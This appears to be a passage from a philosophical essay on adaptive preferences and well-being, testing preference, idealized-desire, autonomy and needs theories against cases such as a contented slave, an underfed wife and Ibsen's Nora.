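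Nussbaum's argument depends on deprived people really preferring the lives they have. The philosopher Harriet Baber denies that they do. She thinks the people in Nussbaum's examples would prefer other lives if they had the options and knew about them. If so, they are badly off because they aren't getting what they prefer, which is what a preference theorist would say. Some people do acquire a taste for bad conditions, but Baber argues that satisfying that taste usually still makes them better off, and that their lives are bad because they lack better alternatives.

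Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, adds that critics have mistaken the preference theory for a theory about desires. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, and it can remain after the desire has gone. A woman who gave up hope of going to school twenty years ago might never think about it now but still accept at once if someone offered her a place.

People's preferences are easy to misread from their choices when all their options are poor. Pettigrew describes a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. Suppose he would rather have a relationship with a woman and stay in the community than have one with a man and be thrown out. That doesn't show that he prefers relationships with women, since he may just be choosing the combination he finds less bad. The underfed wife may be doing the same, if she prefers eating little and being respected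 to eating well and being despised. She would then be much worse off, by her own ranking, than if she could eat well and be respected.

Baber is probably right about a great many real people, and outsiders who think they have found a deformed preference should first consider whether the person just has bad options. But Baber sometimes relies on more than actual preferences, because a woman doesn't always prefer now what she would prefer if she knew about other lives. Her reply also doesn't help with Ruth, who knows exactly what the street is like and no longer cares about it.

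### Whether adaptation is the problem

Dale Dorsey thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to adaptation. He claims that adaptive preferences raise no special problem for a theory of what is good for people, because if anything is wrong with the preferences in the standard examples, it can't be that they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether anything is wrong with them.

This is plausible because many harmless preferences are adaptive. Pettigrew mentions a teenager who wants above all to be a great composer, learns that she has little talent for music and a lot for philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy. Few people would deny that succeeding as a philosopher is good for her. Pettigrew also describes a gay man in a homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. He joins a group of activists only because he can't defeat the homophobia by himself, but in time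 he finds meaning in the shared work. His new preference seems worth satisfying even though he developed it under an unjust restriction. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that one can identify them by how the person appraises the preference. The teenager would presumably pass this test, but so might the slave, who could say sincerely that he is glad to want what he wants.

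Dorsey's point is clearer if we compare Ruth with Clara, who has never wanted to be anywhere but a library, so her preferences haven't adapted to anything. The caretaker locks the other four doors of her house too. If Ruth is missing something in year ten, Clara seems to be missing it too, and it must have to do with the locked doors or the caretaker's power over them. Anyone who thinks that Ruth is badly off and Clara isn't has to explain why Ruth's history makes the difference.

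*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, offers one explanation, which is that some adaptive preferences rest on a mistake in reasoning. People keep their old reasons in name but change what those reasons mean. For example, a clerk who has always wanted responsible work might start calling his filing "responsible" after he fails to get promoted. This may well be common, but it doesn't cover everyone who adapts. Ruth, for instance, need not have reasoned at all. It is also unclear why satisfying a preference should be bad because the preference began with a mistake.

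### Arneson's pill

The most obvious difference between Ruth and Clara is that Ruth used to want to go out. Perhaps her earlier preferences still count, or perhaps we should judge how well she is doing by the whole life she would choose rather than by adding up her satisfied desires.

Whole-life preferences deal well with one of Parfit's examples, which Zinke quotes. Someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifetime's supply. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The running total of satisfied desires goes up every day, but most people would rather not lead that life, and might still think so after years of injections.

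A thought experiment by Richard Arneson is harder to answer. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly replace all his desires with ones for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would be more satisfied over his whole life if he took it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a version in which he would still abandon Sam but would spend his days happily reading about science, which makes it harder to attribute the problem to the quality of his new tastes. By stipulation, he would not want to reverse the effects afterwards. He would presumably prefer his present life before taking the pill and his new one after it, so which whole life he prefers depends on when he is asked.

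John Rawls complained that people who accepted such offers would be "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for a more satisfying life. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

The essay on replaceability defends the stronger view that taking the pill would be worse for Arneson if he prefers not to take it. If he refuses, the new desires will never exist, so nothing will frustrate them. If he takes it, he loses what he cares about now. On this view, satisfying preferences is good, but creating satisfied preferences is not good in itself. This would give Zinke's rule a basis in preferences, without any appeal to autonomy.

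It also changes Ruth's result. If only the desires she had before the caretaker locked any doors count, her score just after he locks three is still −8. In year ten she can satisfy a desire of strength 3 and has lost access to things she wanted with a total strength of 17, so her score is −14. Her score now falls as he locks more doors, and her passion for the library doesn't raise it.

But giving earlier preferences this authority can also count against freeing someone. Suppose that after a few years of freedom the contented slave would have forgotten his garden, his friends and the horses, and would be passionate about his own business in a distant city. His position is then much like Arneson's, and the same reasoning implies that freeing him would be worse for him. One could reply that Arneson's attachments deserve protection because they are his own, whereas the slave formed his under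 an owner's power. That may be right, but then the authority of earlier preferences depends on how free the person was when he formed them.

Some people have no earlier preferences to appeal to. If the slave was born on the estate and has never wanted to live anywhere else, nobody took away his desire to leave. A child's upbringing shapes nearly everything they will later want, so a theorist who refuses to count preferences that depend on the choice being made has little basis for deciding whether to raise the child for freedom or contented service.

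### Accepting that the contented person is well off

A defender of actual preferences can also accept the verdict. Zinke tells readers who don't mind the consequences of the preference adjustment machine that this is fine and they needn't read the rest of the paper. The position is attractive because its defenders don't have to tell a woman who likes her life, and has thought about it, that it is going badly for her. They can still say that most people in her circumstances are frustrated, that those who have adapted often suffered while adapting, and that her daughters may want more than she does.

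People who judge well-being by satisfied preferences also have to accept that more freedom can make people worse off. Elster discusses a wartime study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. Sociologists have usually attributed this to raised expectations. Elster suggests that better chances may instead have released the soldiers from sour grapes, so that they began to want promotion. On that explanation, soldiers in the other services were less frustrated because they had stopped hoping for promotion.

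Suppose the slave's owner is considering freeing him, and correctly predicts that he would then come to want much more than he could get. Someone who accepts the verdict can still say that it is wrong to own him and that the owner must free him anyway. But they will have to agree if the owner says that the slave would be better off staying.

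## Correcting preferences before counting them

Most preference theorists don't want to agree with the owner. They think some preferences are defective, and that a theory of well-being should correct or exclude these before adding up the rest. They disagree about what makes a preference defective. It might be something the person doesn't know, how they came to have the preference, their attitude to having it, or what they prefer.

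### What people would want if they knew more

Ignorance is the least controversial defect. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would do her little good. What she would want if she knew more seems a better guide, and philosophers have spelled this idea out in at least three ways:

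- Richard Brandt counted the desires that would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant information to mind. According to Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, he limited this information to the accepted science of the person's day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic.
- Harsanyi, besides full information and careful reasoning, required a state of mind suitable for rational choice.
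- Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want for the actual, uninformed person.

Railton's version avoids a problem with the other two. A tourist who knew everything about Rome wouldn't want a guidebook, so his informed desires don't support buying one. But he would want his ignorant self to have one.

The information test works well on Ibsen's Nora. She expects Torvald to take the blame for her when the truth about the loan comes out. He thinks of his own reputation instead, and when she sees this, she leaves him. The simplified Nora has no such discovery to make, because her husband really would never deny her anything.

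The underfed wife may not know how much harm her diet is doing, and if she knew, she might eat more. Her deference is harder to change. Hawkins discusses a similar woman, who could learn all about the healthier lives available to her elsewhere and still find that they don't fit her idea of how a woman should behave. If she defers only because she thinks women are less intelligent than men, learning the truth will change her mind, but most people's values don't depend so completely on one factual belief. She might also discover that she can't both live pleasantly and be what she considers a good wife, and decide to give up the pleasant life.

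The slave is an even harder case, because the theory has to compare whole lives. His informed self must know what each possible life would be like to live. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" over all of them and doubts that anyone could have it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argued that the approach is unworkable.

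Suppose the slave's informed self has to compare staying on the estate with running a business in a distant city. A description isn't enough, so he lives both lives. If he lives in the city first and remembers it, he won't find out what the estate is like for someone who, like the slave, has never been anywhere else. Sobel considered erasing the memory of each life before the next one begins and restoring all the memories at the end. The informed self would then remember loving the garden with no interest in business, and loving business with no interest in the garden. He couldn't decide between the two lives just by consulting these memories. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations this theory removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

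Even if the informed self is possible, he may be very different from the actual person. After experiencing thousands of lives, he might find the slave's garden as dull as an adult finds a toddler's blocks. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, points out that the informed self's preferences might then be a poor guide to the actual person's good. Rosati holds that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it.

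She also argued, according to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), that the theory can't properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be. A timid man might want to become brave, and it isn't obvious why he should take advice from a well-informed version of himself who is still timid. Beaulieu replies by treating the man's ideals as part of his motivation, in which case the informed version would presumably have them too.

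These objections are weaker against a modest version of the theory, on which people need only the facts that bear on their choice. But the philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that preferences *make* things good should want to improve them. It makes sense to change the batteries in a watch because the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. Enoch suspects that philosophers who idealize preferences already have the right answers in mind and adjust the procedure until it produces them.

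Sobel replies in a later paper that the aim is to make sure people's preferences respond to what the options are really like. Someone comparing ice cream flavours should first get rid of the taste of toothpaste, so that they react to the ice cream alone. This doesn't require any view about which flavour should win.

This is a good reason to inform the slave, but it is equally a reason to accept his answer. If he understands what life outside would be like and still prefers the estate, his preference counts. Ruth's preference counts too, because she already knows the street.

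### How people came to want it

Growing up on the estate may have distorted the slave's tastes so that he can't judge the options fairly. Under historical theories of autonomy, which build on this idea, a preference counts only if the person acquired it in the right way.

Every preference has causes, so if only uncaused preferences counted, none would. Clara loves libraries because of her genes, her parents, her teachers or some combination of these, and she chose none of them. The theorist therefore has to separate acceptable causes from unacceptable ones without first asking whether the resulting preference is a good one to have.

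Christman's answer is to ask the person. His test, as Hawkins sets it out, goes as follows:

1. Find out whether the person acquired the preference under conditions that prevented them from reflecting on what was happening.
2. If they could reflect, ask whether they would have resisted the preference had they paid attention to how they were acquiring it.
3. If they couldn't, ask whether they would have resisted had they been able to reflect and paid attention.

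Christman first held that a preference is a person's own only if they would not have resisted its development. He has since emphasized whether the person feels alienated from the preference in light of its history, because people can acquire good values by bad means.

Hawkins finds a case that suits this test in Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), about Hindu widows in the 1930s. They live in poverty in a special home and beg for food. A young man tells one of them, Shakuntala, that families invented the rules for widows to save the cost of feeding and caring for them. She is shocked, but by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape. Learning why other people had wanted her to have certain values seems to have been enough to change her mind, without anyone telling her what to value.

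Shakuntala minded, but not everyone would. Hawkins imagines a girl whose loving parents bring her up to be subservient. They forbid her to play with the children of a neighbouring group that thinks differently, and send her to a school that teaches subservience every day and severely punishes girls who show signs of thinking for themselves. She trusts her parents and teachers, so she wouldn't resist even if she reflected on her upbringing. Most readers would resist because they already believe that one-sided teaching is suspicious and that people should be free to talk to their neighbours. Her subservience therefore passes the test if the test uses her own values, while using the readers' values settles the result before she is asked anything.

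The same problem arises for a slave born on the estate, who had no earlier values that could have led him to resist. Ibsen's Nora says that she took her opinions from her father and then passed into her husband's hands. It's hard to know what she would have objected to as a small child who adored her father.

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes instead that a preference is authentic if it has no covert explanation, roughly one that works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realizes that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. This is an attractive answer to the worry about causes, because Clara's love of libraries can have an explanation as long as she could learn it and still love them. It doesn't require an imaginary child either. But the slave could know that he likes the estate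 because he grew up there and his owner wanted him to be content, and still be glad that his owner succeeded, so his preference would count as authentic on Colburn's test.

Colburn's condition may also exclude too much. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon thinks that almost everybody holds some preferences for reasons that are necessarily hidden from them. If a free person has as many of these preferences as the slave, excluding them all will not show that the slave is worse off.

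### Being glad to want it

A person's present attitude to a preference might disqualify it even if its history doesn't. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" drew attention to the desires people have about their desires. One drug addict hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, while another is glad of his and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but a theorist of well-being can borrow the distinction and count a preference only if the person wants to have it and to act on it. This excludes the first addict's craving. It also excludes the craving for a daily injection in Parfit's example, if the person would rather not have it.

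The slave is glad that he loves his garden, the underfed wife defends her sacrifice when questioned, and the simplified Nora does not object to her own tastes, so all three pass a test of endorsement. Asking for endorsement at a higher level would not help, because an owner with the powers of Zinke's machine could shape those higher-level preferences too.

Raibley makes a related proposal based on values instead of higher-order desires. He points out that a diner waiting for ketchup, or a driver in a rage, may want something intensely without thinking it matters much. In his view, a person does well to the extent that they have values, act successfully on them, and maintain the physical and psychological traits that make this success reliable. This gives a good account of the underfed wife, who acts on her values while malnutrition destroys her ability to keep doing so. The slave is healthy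 and skilled, and he succeeds at what he values. His success depends on his owner staying kind, but Raibley's condition doesn't cover this because it concerns only the person's own traits.

L. W. Sumner combined endorsement with the tests for information and origin. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that well-being is "authentic happiness". To be happy in his sense, a person must judge that the conditions of their life meet their standards, and must feel fulfilled by that life. The happiness is authentic if it is informed, meaning that further information wouldn't change the person's assessment of their life, and autonomous, meaning that the values behind the assessment are the person's own. Sumner didn't commit to one theory of autonomy, but he thought Christman's approach was the most promising.

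Sumner designed these conditions partly with Sen's examples in mind, such as the dominated housewife who learns to take pleasure in small mercies. A housewife would fail them if she were content only because she had never heard of any other life, or if she would stop being content once she found out who had encouraged her to be. But the trusting girl in Hawkins's example would meet them as an adult, because she would pass Christman's test and would judge any new information by the values she learned at school.

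Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. The charge is understandable, since both conditions depend on the person's own reactions. New information matters only if it would change their assessment, and the history of their values matters only if they would have objected to it. If a contented slave learned all the facts about his life and how his values were formed, and his assessment did not change, he would be as well off as he thinks he is. Badhwar, in *Happiness*, complains that the theory counts even paradigmatically inauthentic people as authentic.

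People can also misjudge their lives because they think too little of themselves. Hawkins's examples come from novels. Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, stays for years with a husband who beats her. She wants the beatings to stop, but he has told her so often that she is stupid and ugly that she has little idea how much better her life could be. Quoyle, in Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, adores a wife who robs and despises him. Telling such people about their talents may not help, because low self-worth is partly a feeling and can outlast the false beliefs that caused it.

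A person can come to believe he is worthless without having been abused. Hawkins retells Quoyle's story without the abuse. He is born unusually sensitive to rejection, and his parents mostly praise good looks and assertiveness. He adopts their standards to win their approval, fails to meet them, and ends up thinking he is worthless. His own temperament partly explains this attitude, so it is hard to call it alien to him. A theorist could add a requirement of adequate self-esteem, but would then have to say how much is adequate. People generally judge that by whether a person's choices are bad for them, which the theory was supposed to determine.

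### Preferences that conflict with flourishing

Serene Khader, who described the underfed wife, thinks the trouble lies in what such preferences are for. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that title, gives her definition, under which a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
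2. The person formed it under conditions that are bad for basic flourishing.
3. We believe the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

This is narrower than the sense of "adaptive" that covers Ruth and the fox. The preference needn't be irrational or unconscious, and the person needn't have devalued anything because it was out of reach. Khader avoids claiming that the bad conditions *cause* the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. She also keeps her account of flourishing vague and minimal so people from different cultures can accept it.

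The underfed wife clearly meets the first two conditions, and she might well change her mind if her community stopped penalizing women who eat more. Once she has enough to eat, though, it is less clear that anything in her life conflicts with *basic* flourishing. The slave and Nora have the same food, health and company as people who flourish. Khader could say that having an owner is inconsistent with basic flourishing, and many people would agree. But then the slave's preference counts as bad because the definition already includes freedom in a good life.

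Critics also worry that talk of adaptive preferences lets comfortable people ignore what others say about their own lives. Begon notes that disabled people report well-being no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. This surprises people without disabilities so much that researchers have called it the disability paradox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that people can entrench existing prejudices when they misapply the idea of adaptive preferences, as they would if they explained the paradox by saying that disabled people have adapted to a tragedy and their reports don't count. Uma Narayan made a similar complaint about Western feminists who treat women in poor countries as "dupes of patriarchy".

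Since Khader wants public institutions to act on her definition, she has to answer this charge. The review describes three mistakes she warns outsiders against. They may think someone prefers a bad situation when she is just making the best of it, as Baber also argued. They may overlook a trade-off that other people have forced on someone. Khader's example is a woman who risks getting HIV from her husband because refusing him would endanger her income and physical safety. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. Anyone who assumes a deaf person must be badly off is probably making this mistake, since deafness doesn't obviously conflict with flourishing on a minimal conception of it.

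Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, or that they generally fail to want what is good for them. They fail to want it in particular areas of life, and often resist in others. She proposes that outsiders work out with these people what flourishing would involve and how to bring it about. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, because an agency that has to persuade the underfed wife can't overrule her. Khader admits that some people really don't prefer to flourish, and that these cases are difficult for her view.

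The reviewer is not convinced that autonomy is irrelevant. One of Khader's arguments is that calling people nonautonomous would encourage disrespectful policies, such as telling them to abandon their values. The reviewer replies that this wouldn't show that they are autonomous. The reply seems right, though it leaves open whether respectful policy needs the concept of autonomy at all.

Begon avoids disrespect by separating questions about well-being from questions about justice. A person can judge how well her life is going and still misjudge what society owes her. A disabled woman who says she has a good life may be right, even if she asks for less help than she is entitled to because she has never been able to count on any. On Begon's account, her circumstances have undermined her autonomy, and we need not suppose that she is bad at reasoning. The division is sensible, but it doesn't settle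 the slave's case, because that case is about his well-being.

### The deferential wife and the slavery contract

Thomas Hill's 1973 paper "Servility and Self-Respect" describes a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She tends not to form interests of her own. She agrees that women are at least men's equals in ability, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it so well.

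Hill's Deferential Wife can pass every test so far. Suppose she knows what other women's lives are like, and her parents raised her with affection and without the special school, so that the history of her values is no more suspicious than anyone else's. She is glad to have these values, and she eats properly. A theorist who uses only these tests must conclude that she is doing well.

Hill argued that the Deferential Wife is servile because she fails to understand or properly value her own moral rights. His case didn't rest on her well-being. A woman who knew her rights and gave way to her husband for a good reason wouldn't be servile. This criticism is plausible, but it relies on a moral claim about equality that the Deferential Wife doesn't fully appreciate, so a theorist who discards her preferences on those grounds is doing more than correcting them by her own standards.

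John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) raises the issue in a purer form, because the person starts out free. Mill thought society should generally let adults run their own lives, but he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. The man would be using his liberty to give up all future use of it, and Mill held that the principle of freedom can't require that he should be "free not to be free". Mill would refuse to enforce the contract even if the man had a liberal upbringing, had read widely, had thought about it for years, and wanted to be the sort of person who signs it.

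Anyone who wants to correct preferences faces a dilemma. If the test for acceptable preferences is neutral about their content, someone can pass it and still choose servitude. The theorist can rule this out by requiring that preferences be compatible with independence, self-respect or freedom, but that assumes these things are good for people, and preferences were supposed to explain what is good for people. Enoch's suspicion about idealization is hard to dismiss here, because nobody would exclude servitude without already believing that it is bad.

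### Ways out of the dilemma

Mill's argument against slavery contracts suggests a reason to distrust irrevocable choices that doesn't assume freedom is good in itself. He thought that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable, or at least endurable, to him. People learn from experience, so someone who can still change his mind gives new evidence each time he decides not to. A man who has sold himself into slavery can no longer give this evidence, because even if he comes to hate his new life after a month, he can't leave it.

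This works fairly well as an argument against enforcing the contract. It is weaker against servitude that continues to suit the person. Suppose a visitor whom the slave trusts, and who could get him out, asks him every year whether he wants to leave, and every year he says no. The visitor then has as much evidence about him as about a free gardener who likes his job.

Another proposal is to judge a preference by the alternatives a person has. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, bases an account of adaptive preferences on this idea, to criticize injustice without disrespecting the people it affects. A woman who prefers to serve her husband can be autonomous if she has acceptable alternatives, even if she still chooses to serve him, but the same preference is suspect if she has none. This is kinder to the Deferential Wife than Hill's criticism because nobody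 has to tell her that her values are mistaken.

The proposal also distinguishes the slave from the free gardener, if the slave has no acceptable alternative to belonging to his owner. But a theorist has to explain why the missing options matter. One answer is that people judge better when they have real alternatives. In that case the options only help to show what the slave prefers, and if he would prefer the estate anyway, he has lost nothing by not having them. The other answer is that having the options is good for him, or that satisfaction benefits only people who have them. This answer gives the verdict most people want, but it does so by adding freedom to the theory.

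Hawkins considers a way of criticizing the dominated wife's life by appealing to her own psychology. She might appreciate a healthier and more independent life if she were living it and had values that suited it. This criticism would meet Rosati's requirement that people be capable of caring about what is good for them. But the woman can't now recognize the authority of those future values.

It is also hard to see why the values of the other life should take priority. The slave, once free, might be glad he left, but a free man conditioned to love the estate might be just as glad he came. Terlazzo (2018) accepts something like this result in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* She argues that because some experiences transform people, the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. Someone who wants a single verdict on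 the slave needs a reason to favour the free man's point of view over the slave's. They could appeal to how much each man enjoys his life, or how strongly he endorses it, but the slave may do as well as the free man on both.

Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, recommends that subjectivists rely on people's actual attitudes instead of idealized ones. This avoids the problems raised by the stranger with a thousand lives and the child who might have resisted her teachers. But it also leaves the theorist with only the slave's actual attitudes, which are those of a contented person.

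## What a need is, and whether freedom is one

People can need things whatever they think about them, so a theory of needs doesn't have to judge the slave's life by his contentment alone. According to *Basic needs in normative contexts* (Pölzler, 2021), the guiding idea is that our first priority should be to make sure everybody has enough food, water, shelter and so on. The slave has enough of all these, so a needs theorist who thinks his life lacks something has to show that freedom is a need too. Whether it is depends on what makes something a need.

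### Mary's hat

If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer is perhaps to avoid sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses this example to introduce a dispute about whether every claim of need has the form "A needs X in order to Y".

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that a need is always a need for something in order to achieve some end, and that only the end matters morally. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but this gives nobody a reason to hand him one. Barry admitted that in some central cases everyone can tell roughly what the end is, such as health. He still thought that need was "derivative" and that the only interesting questions were about the ends.

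If Barry is right, needs alone can't explain what is wrong with the slave's life. The slave needs freedom to start a business in a distant city, but he doesn't want to start one. A theorist who appeals to needs has to say why starting one should matter to the slave. If it matters only when he wants it, the theorist has gone back to preferences. If it matters whether or not he wants it, the theorist has adopted an objective list, and the word "need" adds nothing to it.

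David Wiggins replied that Barry had confused two senses of "need". Someone who says that a baby needs its nappy changed would be puzzled if a listener asked what for. In this categorical sense, saying that a person needs something already means that they will come to harm without it, so the speaker hasn't left out a further goal.

Wiggins seems to be right about the word "need", but his point doesn't settle whether the slave needs freedom. That depends on whether having an owner harms the slave. If harm just means the frustration of what someone wants, he suffers none. So a needs theory can differ from a preference theory only if it explains harm in some other way.

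Wiggins also proposed a test for the needs that matter most, which he called vital. A need is vital if going without it is seriously bad for the person, nothing can change that, and hardly anything else will do instead. It is hard to say whether freedom passes, because that depends on why unfreedom is harmful. The slave's owner gives him most of what free people use their freedom to get. A kind owner is therefore a fairly good substitute for freedom if the harm lies in missing those things, but nothing could be a substitute if the harm lies in having an owner at all.

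### Needing what one does not want

Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, explains that needs are objective and preferences are not. His example is a diabetic, who needs insulin even if he has never heard of it. A person's preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on their attitudes, but their need for clean water depends on their body and on the water. Gough lists adaptation among his reasons for rejecting both preference satisfaction and happiness as measures of well-being.

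The case of the underfed wife shows the advantage. Suppose she needs 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay healthy and gets 1,500. She is 500 short, and will still be 500 short after twenty years of sincerely defending her sacrifice. By contrast, Ruth's score on the actual-preference theory returned to its maximum once she stopped wanting to go out.

But a theory that ignores people's attitudes can't check its list by watching what they pursue. Gough accepts that people may want things that harm them and feel no desire for things they need. The theorist has to look elsewhere for evidence, and for food there is plenty, because people who don't get enough of it fall ill. It is less clear what the equivalent of malnutrition would be for freedom. A miserable slave may have symptoms, but the contented one has none. (Some psychologists do count autonomy as a need, and they look for such symptoms.)

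Adaptation can also affect needs through other people's expectations. Central heating, refrigerators and the internet were once luxuries, and many people now call them needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the suspicion that a need is only a desire whose satisfaction society has come to expect. If so, a wife wouldn't count as needing her own money in a society where nobody expects her to have any. Herbert Marcuse distinguished true needs from false ones partly to avoid this problem.

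### Four accounts of harm

The main accounts of need differ mostly in what they count as harm. Doyal and Gough (1991) gave the most detailed account in *A theory of human need*, and Harry Frankfurt, David Braybrooke and David Miller have given others.

| Account | What harms a person | What people need as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Going without something they require whatever they desire, or something they can't stop desiring | Medicine for the sick; a drug for an addict |
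| Braybrooke | Being unable to act as a parent, householder, worker and citizen | Food, rest, companionship, education, social recognition, sex, recreation, freedom from harassment |
| Miller | Being unable to live a minimally decent life in their own society | Food in any society; literacy in a technologically advanced one |
| Doyal and Gough | Being unable to take part in their form of life without serious limitations | Physical health and autonomy |

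On Frankfurt's account, a slave who can't stop longing to leave needs his freedom much as an addict needs a drug. The contented slave has no such longing. A Stoic who wanted to leave but could drop the wish whenever he chose wouldn't be harmed either, because Frankfurt thought that denying people what they could choose not to want does them no harm. So on this account the need for freedom can disappear along with the desire. Frankfurt could avoid this by comparing freedom to medicine, which the sick need whether or not they want it, but then he would have to say what illness the slave has.

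Braybrooke's list includes freedom from harassment, which for him includes not being continually frightened. Nobody harasses or frightens the slave, and he could have everything else on the list too. But Braybrooke derived the list by considering what a person must have to make a genuine choice about taking up each role, and the slave does worse by that test. The law treats him as property, so he can't choose to be a citizen, and he can be a parent only as long as his owner leaves his children alone.

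That is a real difference between the slave and the free gardener, and Braybrooke can point to it without mentioning what either man wants. But it comes from the slave's legal position, so it doesn't apply to Nora. Suppose the law gave her a vote and a right to work, but her husband kept the power to stop her using either. He would never use that power, so she could take up all four roles. To say that her choice still isn't genuine, Braybrooke would have to agree with Pettit that unused power makes people unfree.

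Miller's account of needs depends on what a society regards as a decent life. He argues that needs can vary between societies and still be objective, and literacy is a good example, since a person who can't read really is worse off where everyone else can. Domination is different, because if a society thinks a well-treated slave has a decent life *for a slave*, then on this account his needs are met, and the more completely people accept slavery, the less a slave needs. Miller could instead use the standard that the free members of that society apply to themselves, since few slave owners would have called slavery a decent life for their own sons. He would then need a reason to apply the owners' standard to everyone, and the obvious reason is that slaves are their equals.

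### How Doyal and Gough derive autonomy

Doyal and Gough wanted an account that would not depend on local standards. As Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, sets it out, their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Serious harm is whatever fundamentally disables people in pursuing their own vision of the good. It isn't the same as feeling anxious or unhappy.
2. People pursue their goals by interacting with others, so anything that disables them in this way also limits their part in social life.
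3. To take part in social life, a person must be able to act. This requires a living body that works properly and a mind that can deliberate and choose.
4. Everyone in every culture therefore needs physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it.
5. A person's autonomy depends on their mental health, on how well they understand their culture and what it expects of them, and on their opportunities to do things that matter in that society.
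6. There is also a higher level, critical autonomy, at which people can question the rules of their culture and try to change them. This requires political freedom.

The third step comes from Kant, but Doyal and Gough took from him only the conditions for acting and being responsible. Kant's own idea of autonomy was much stricter and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, excluded feelings and inclinations.

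The first four steps are persuasive because they start from aims people already have. A monk and a racing driver have different aims, but neither can pursue them in a coma or while so depressed that every choice seems futile. Doyal and Gough don't have to say whose aims are better.

The slave has autonomy in this sense. Gough's minimal conditions are that people can form the aims and beliefs common to their way of life, have enough confidence to want to act, and sometimes act consistently on their aims. They must also see their actions as their own, understand what limits them, and be capable of taking responsibility. The slave plans his planting, knows that frost may ruin it, and blames himself if he forgot to cover the seedlings. Even Celie in *The Color Purple*, whose husband has convinced her that she is stupid, may have enough confidence to meet the conditions, since she runs a household.

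Autonomy at this level also requires some freedom of agency, but Gough admits that the minimum is hard to set because even the most oppressed people make choices. In his 2014 paper he adds that this kind of autonomy exists under totalitarian governments, and that the poor and oppressed have to act autonomously and creatively just to get by. This is probably true, but it means that someone can be autonomous in this sense while another person has complete power over them, so the requirement may not exclude slavery.

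Doyal and Gough supplemented their two basic needs with eleven "intermediate" ones, such as nutritious food, protective housing and a secure childhood. An item goes on the list only if people in all cultures require it for health or autonomy. They left out sexual relationships, which Braybrooke had included, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The same reasoning seems to exclude freedom from an owner, since the contented slave is healthy and, at the basic level, autonomous without it.

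The list does include physical and economic security, which the slave may lack. His owner could sell him tomorrow, and a person in that position doesn't sound secure. But if people are secure when nothing very bad is likely to happen to them, a slave with a reliably kind owner may be more secure than a free labourer who could lose his job. If people are secure only when nobody has the power to ruin them, the slave is insecure, but security in that sense is close to freedom as Pettit defines it.

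Doyal and Gough also argued that people have a right to have their needs met. Every society expects its members to perform duties. It makes no sense to expect this of people who can't, so a society must ensure that its members have what they need to do so. The slave has many duties, so this argument entitles him to good food, medical care and training. A prudent owner would give him all of these anyway.

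### Whether critical autonomy is freedom from an owner

So if Doyal and Gough's theory shows that the slave lacks something, it must be critical autonomy. They define this as the capacity to compare and reflect on cultural rules, work with others to change them, and in extreme cases move to another culture.

Epictetus could compare and reflect on rules better than most free people, and he may have learned to do so while he was a slave. Gough acknowledges that oppressed people often think very critically, and says this is why he and Doyal prefer to define critical autonomy as having both freedom of agency and political freedom. By that definition, the slave lacks critical autonomy however clever he is. So does the underfed wife, even once she has enough to eat, if her society punishes women who try to change its rules.

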